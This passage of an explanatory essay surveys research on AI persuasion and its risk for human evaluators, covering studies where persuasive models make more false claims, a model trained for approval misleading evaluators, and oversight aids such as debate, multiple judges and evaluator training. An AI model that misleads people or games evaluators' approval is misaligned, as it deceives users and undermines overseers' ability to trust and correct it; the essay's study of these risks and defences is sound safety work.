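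The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' factual claims were rated accurate, but the rate was 12.5 percentage points lower for the more persuasive version of GPT-4o than for the other version. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims probably did not make the models more persuasive, since a model told to invent information made more of them but persuaded people no better. The number of claims in a conversation, true or false, was a better predictor of persuasion.

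Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled people. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes, but the AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. The systems also beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points, and none of the 275 people tested on political issues clearly outdid them. In a separate test with real money, an AI raised charitable donations above those after a neutral conversation by about three times as much as the fundraisers did. Participants could hardly tell when they were being misled, as the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with their sense that the other side had lied (0.05).

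*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions about science, logic and probability because they have right answers, whereas a change of political opinion is not necessarily a mistake. Participants answered, discussed some of the questions with an AI for up to five minutes each, and answered again. An assistant that had consistently argued for wrong answers still persuaded them 48% of the time if nobody told them whether their answers were right. An assistant that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time. The questions were deliberately difficult, and students in a preliminary test had done no better than guessing, so these figures are weak evidence about subjects that people know well.

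### How far the danger extends

There is good reason to doubt that AI could find words that override people's judgment, since no one has found an input that reliably does this to an attentive person. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that models and people were almost equally persuasive on average (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations). Those studies used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and the newer models of 2026 did better. Even so, the most persuasive combination in the 2025 experiments shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points out of 100. Training a model with ten times as much computation was associated with an increase of only 1.6 points.

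The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When the 2026 team contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Participants were also paid volunteers who typically talked for about 14 minutes, which few people may choose to do on their own. But fading protects voters more than evaluators, because a single mistaken approval can enter the training data immediately.

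The failure to find a stronger input is also weak evidence that none exists, because nobody has searched very hard. In the 2025 experiments, a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations chose the most promising of 12 or 20 replies at each turn. The best of 12 draws from a bell curve is, on average, only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. Hackenburg and colleagues consider their result a likely lower bound, because they allowed selection only among replies that followed the same instructions. Wen and colleagues used models with 7 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards.

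A commercial developer could search for much longer. Jones and colleagues cite a figure of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users. If one in a thousand rated one answer each week, the company would collect 700,000 judgments a week, more than 12 times the number of conversations behind that reward model. Better attacks have also changed the results before. Altered photographs had little effect on people until researchers used robust networks to design them. This is a reason to keep testing, but it does not show that a much stronger input exists.

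### Helping evaluators

Limiting how much and how fast an AI can write removes some of its advantage. In the 2026 persuasion study, the AI averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching, but it still shifted opinions by nearly 10 points. They did not test a limit on total contact, such as a maximum number of conversations. A time limit could backfire if it left evaluators too little time to check an answer, as seems to have happened with the long passages.

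Irving and Askell suggested using several judges. Majority voting reduces errors if individual judges are usually right, but increases them if they are usually wrong. Both situations occurred in Wen and colleagues' first case. Before the model's training, evaluators were wrong 42.9% of the time. If five of them had erred independently at that rate on every question, their majority would have been wrong about 37% of the time. After training, the individual error rate was 58.5%, and under the same assumptions the majority's would have been about 66%.

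Judges may also share a weakness. In the example with 100 outputs, averaging the ratings of five judges with independent errors would raise the gain in quality from 1.8 to 2.3 units. If half the variance of each judge's error came from a shared weakness, the gain would rise only to 2.0, and adding more judges would barely increase it.

In debate, a method that Irving and Askell describe in detail, two AI systems defend different answers and a person decides which gave more true and useful information. The method is meant to let an honest debater expose a lie that the judge would have missed alone. In their informal test with people, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it. The judge saw only their arguments and one pixel that each debater revealed at the end. The honest debater usually won by making the liar commit to claims about smaller and smaller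 areas, until a single pixel could show who was right.

In a less successful trial debate, about theoretical computer science, a lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps judges who are good enough but amplifies the biases of those who aren't.

Later experiments with language models were encouraging. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who could not see a passage answered questions about it correctly 88% of the time after reading a debate between two models, compared with 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made judges more accurate, whereas judges became less accurate when Wen and colleagues trained a single model to win approval. This may be because a debater's opponent can point out errors, although the two experiments also differed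 in other ways.

AI can also help evaluators by criticizing an answer, breaking a task into parts or writing tests for a program. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have seldom tested this kind of help on errors that mislead people. They also tried to detect wrong programs from a model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval.

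Training people is another option. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who learned how language models work by playing the part of one had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by an AI. If half of an untrained group were persuaded, about 37% of a trained group would be. But persuasion fell in all three scenarios, including one where the AI recommended a hotel ethically, so the training may have made people more resistant to advice in general without making them better at recognizing bad advice.

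Feedback helped people tell good advice from bad in a study by Jones and colleagues. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Developers can give evaluators this kind of practice only on questions whose answers someone already knows.
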